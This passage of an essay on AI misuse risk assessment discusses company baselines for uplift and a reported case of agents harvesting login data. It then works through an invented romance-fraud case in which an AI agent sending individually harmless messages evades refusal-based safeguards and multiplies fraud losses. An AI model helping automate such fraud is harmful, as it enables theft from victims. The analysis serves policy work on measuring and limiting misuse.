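The alternatives open to offenders are the hardest to measure, and companies use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices is set relative to the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons to the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind also considers other public models. It reasons that releasing another model adds little risk if those models are as capable and poorly protected.

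That reasoning is correct for a single release but can mislead when every company uses it. Suppose fraudsters can use any of five equally good models, which together add $50 million of harm a year. Withdrawing one would change almost nothing, so each company could truthfully report an uplift near zero. An assessment should therefore give two figures for added harm, one relative to a world without this model and one relative to a world without any such model. Anthropic goes some way towards this by committing to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, and by requiring its board's approval when a decision depends heavily on the comparison with competitors.

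Records of misuse already show speed and scale well. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. It reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. The missing figures are how many of those hours a person spent supervising, and how long the same theft would have taken without agents. A company could count instructions and approvals in its own logs, though not the work a user does elsewhere. It should count these for a random sample of banned accounts as well as for the most striking cases.

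Public records of the tools that people connect to agents could give earlier warning of misuse risks. *How are AI agents used?* estimates that tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. An unofficial calendar tool appeared four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. A similar rise in tools for making payments might show that a step in fraud that takes a lot of human effort will soon take less. The study's method, which was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, counts downloads, so it can't show whether anyone used a tool or for what.

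### A fraud assessed twice

An invented case shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A fraudster befriends strangers online for two weeks and then asks each for $1,000. Talking to each stranger takes 4.5 hours, and 5% of them pay. Collecting and moving each payment takes another 10 hours, so each victim takes (4.5 ÷ 0.05) + 10 = 100 hours of work. A hundred people commit this fraud, each working 1,000 hours a year, so each has 10 victims a year and together they take $1 million.

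A developer about to release a new model has already decided to add safeguards if the model would increase losses by more than $500,000 a year.

The developer first tests the model's advice. The model refuses most requests for help with fraud or answers them in generalities. In a small trial with harmless requests, people who read its advice persuade 5.5% of strangers, compared with 5% without it. The work per victim falls from 100 hours to about 92, and yearly losses rise by $89,000, or 9%. The developer concludes that the model needs no further safeguards.

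The assessment then tests execution by having an agent built on the same model hold the conversations. Each message looks harmless. The agent is less persuasive than a person, and only 3% of strangers comply. But each conversation takes only nine minutes (0.15 hours) of a person's time, so the work per victim falls to (0.15 ÷ 0.03) + 10 = 15 hours. If labour were the only limit, each fraudster could defraud 67 people a year.

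Other evidence shows that access to accounts also limits how many victims a fraudster can take money from. Banks and police estimate that a typical fraudster in this market can access enough accounts to move money from 25 victims a year. That limit didn't matter without an agent, because nobody had time for more than 10 or 11.

| | No AI | Advice | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who pay | 5% | 5.5% | 3% |
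| Fraudster's hours per victim | 100 | 92 | 15 |
| Total cost per victim | $600 | $559 | $192 |
| Conversations at once | 8 | 8 | 33 |
| Victims per fraudster per year | 10 | 10.9 | 25 |
| Binding step | Conversation | Conversation | Moving the money |

The total cost includes the fraudster's time at $5 an hour, $0.50 for each conversation the agent holds, and $100 per victim for the use of somebody's account. The agent cuts the fraudster's hours by 85% but the total cost by only 68%, because it doesn't make accounts any cheaper.

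The existing fraudsters now take $2.5 million, an increase of $1.5 million. Because fraud is easier, it also attracts 60 newcomers, who have fewer accounts and defraud five victims each, adding $300,000. Interviews with convicted fraudsters suggest that 40% of such newcomers would otherwise have committed other crimes, causing $2,500 of harm per person a year, which subtracts $60,000. The net increase is $1.74 million, almost 20 times the estimate from the test of advice and more than three times the developer's limit.

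The choice of test changes the remedy as well as the verdict. After the test of advice, the obvious precaution would have been to train the model to refuse more questions about fraud, but this would barely affect an agent that sends friendly messages. The results of the execution test support limiting how many personal conversations one customer can automate and restricting the supply of accounts, which the banks control.

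Measuring only the labour saved would have led to the opposite error, an overestimate. With 67 victims per fraudster, the estimated increase from existing fraudsters would have been $5.7 million instead of $1.5 million.

### Uncertainty and false precision

Critics could fairly object that nobody knows how many people will take up a fraud because it has become easier, and that a figure such as $1.74 million looks far more reliable than it is. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed most about this kind of quantity. A precise-looking number can also end a debate too soon, especially when the company that calculated it wants to release the model.

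Google DeepMind estimates the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. It calls these estimates highly uncertain, but even a rough magnitude helps it decide which scenarios matter most. It declines to estimate the risks of automated AI research because those scenarios are abstract and have no history to draw on. This distinction seems sensible, and by the same standard the harm from fraud and hacking is worth estimating, since both are common and have left decades of records.

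A company that judges the time saved by an agent "insufficient" to cause severe harm is making an uncertain assumption about how many people were held back by the time required, even if it refuses to calculate a number. If the company writes that assumption as a range, outsiders can criticize it.

Ranges also show which uncertainties affect the decision. In the next table, one input of the fraud example changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

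| Input | Range | Net increase in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Victims whose payments a fraudster can move | 12 to 60 a year | $0.4 million to $5.2 million |
| Newcomers | 0 to 300 | $1.5 million to $2.7 million |
| Newcomers who give up other crimes | All to none | $1.65 million to $1.8 million |
| Strangers who pay the agent | 1% to 5% | No change |
| Supervision per conversation | 3 to 30 minutes | No change |

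The number of newcomers is the most speculative input, but it doesn't affect this decision, because the increase is three times the developer's limit even with no newcomers. The agent's persuasiveness and need for supervision, which a laboratory could measure most precisely, don't affect it either as long as the supply of accounts is what limits fraudsters. Only the supply of accounts could bring the increase below $500,000.

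Changing one input at a time can hide the effects of combinations. If only 1% of strangers paid and each conversation also needed 30 minutes of supervision, each victim would take 60 hours of work. Labour would then limit the scam again, to about 17 victims a year, and the net increase would fall to $0.9 million. An analyst should therefore also vary the inputs together, as the simulations in Murray and colleagues' models do.

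This helps only if the ranges are wide enough, and experts are often overconfident. A company could also choose ranges that favour release. It can reduce both problems by publishing the ranges before it runs the tests and letting outside reviewers propose wider ones. Later incident data would show whether the real figures fell within the ranges.

Sometimes the range will still include the limit, as it does here for the supply of accounts. The missing information is about money mules, so the developer can't get it by testing its model more thoroughly. It would have to ask the banks, and could meanwhile limit how many conversations each customer's agents may hold.
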